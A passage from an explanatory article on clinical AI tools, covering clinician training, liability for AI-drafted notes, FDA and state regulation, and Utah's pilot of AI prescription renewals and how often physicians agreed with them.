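Training is an obvious remedy, but many clinicians don't get any. In a KLAS study of clinicians who use Epic's EHR, 75% had no guidance on its AI tools (Pennic, 2026, *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report*). The Pakistani trial suggests that 20 hours of instruction isn't enough to stop flawed advice from doing harm, but it had no untrained group, so training may still have helped.

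Pennic (2026) reports in *Heidi Health Releases Pressure Points 2026 Report on Global Clinical AI Adoption* that 83% of clinicians in Heidi's survey had adopted AI before their workplace had an official policy on it. A small practice doesn't need a long policy, but it should at least decide which tools staff may use with patient information and who checks each kind of output.

Many clinicians also have little say over which AI they work with. In Rock Health's survey of family physicians and other primary care clinicians, 65% had limited or no input into purchases. The owner of an independent practice has more control than most because she can cancel a subscription, but her employees may not have that choice. Even she may find it hard to give up a tool once the schedule depends on it.

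### Who is liable for a signed note?

The clinician who signs a note is responsible for its contents, whether a person or software drafted it. In malpractice cases, courts generally consider whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. A clinician who signed a note with the wrong drug dose would find it difficult to defend the mistake on the grounds that the software wrote it.

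Clinicians have always been responsible for their notes, so Yesil Science's *AI scribes shift malpractice risk to doctors* (2026) is a little misleading when it calls this a massive shift in liability. But clinicians now also answer for mistakes they didn't make. A patient or practice might also have a claim against the software company, but would first have to show that the software caused the error. A lawsuit can begin years after the visit, by which time Elation will normally have erased the transcript.

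In the TechTarget article, Andrews calls for "shared accountability" between clinicians and vendors. Physicians told the AMA that clear liability rules would make it easier to adopt AI. Shared liability would also give vendors a stronger reason to reduce errors, because customers now bear many of the consequences when an error is missed.

Federal law leaves many of these tools outside medical device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decisions isn't a device if it meets several conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on such software and relaxed its approach to some tools that give a single recommendation instead of a list of options. A scribe that only writes up the visit generally isn't a device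 either. The exemption for decision support software rests on the assumption that a clinician who can see the evidence will judge it independently, and the results of Chanda and colleagues are a reason to doubt that.

Some state laws also depend on the clinician's review. California requires practices to label AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. Texas allows clinicians to use AI in diagnosis as long as they review the records it creates and tell patients they use it. Neither law can ensure that the review is careful.

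### AI that acts without a clinician

Some companies and researchers argue that routine care shouldn't need a clinician's approval. Approval takes time, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood pressure pills. Trials summarized in *AI Consilium* also give their view some support, since physicians working with a language model didn't consistently do better than the model alone. If a physician's review doesn't improve the result, it adds delay and cost without making patients safer.

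But those trials used prepared cases, in which someone had already collected the relevant facts. In a clinic, a physician may notice that a patient is short of breath or hasn't understood the instructions, and an AI that reads only text would miss these signs.

Utah is testing the idea on prescription renewals. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A patient asks for a renewal, and the AI checks the prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends an approved renewal to the pharmacy. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one or change the treatment, according to Healthesystems. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

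In the pilot's first phase, which covers the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each prescription renewal, although Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required." The pilot was still in that phase when its first five months of results came out in May.

TechTarget reports that in those months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. So for every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that the physician would not have, though some of these may have been harmless differences of opinion. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has started an independent review.

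The 91% is also well below the 99% agreement on treatment plans in the company's earlier data, which convinced its founders that the AI could safely renew prescriptions, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The two figures measure different tasks, but the 91% comes from the task the AI is meant to do. Neither figure covers renewals without a physician's review, which are the purpose of the pilot.

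Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, thinks Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot deserves serious consideration. She also points out in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* that a patient who no longer sees a physician for renewals loses a chance at preventive care. At a renewal visit, a family physician might notice that a patient is overdue for a cancer screening or has stopped taking the drug.

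Accountability for AI prescription renewals is less settled than for a signed note. Utah has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's terms of service also disclaim liability for harm its products cause. A patient harmed by a renewal that no physician approved might have to challenge those terms in court before anyone is held responsible.
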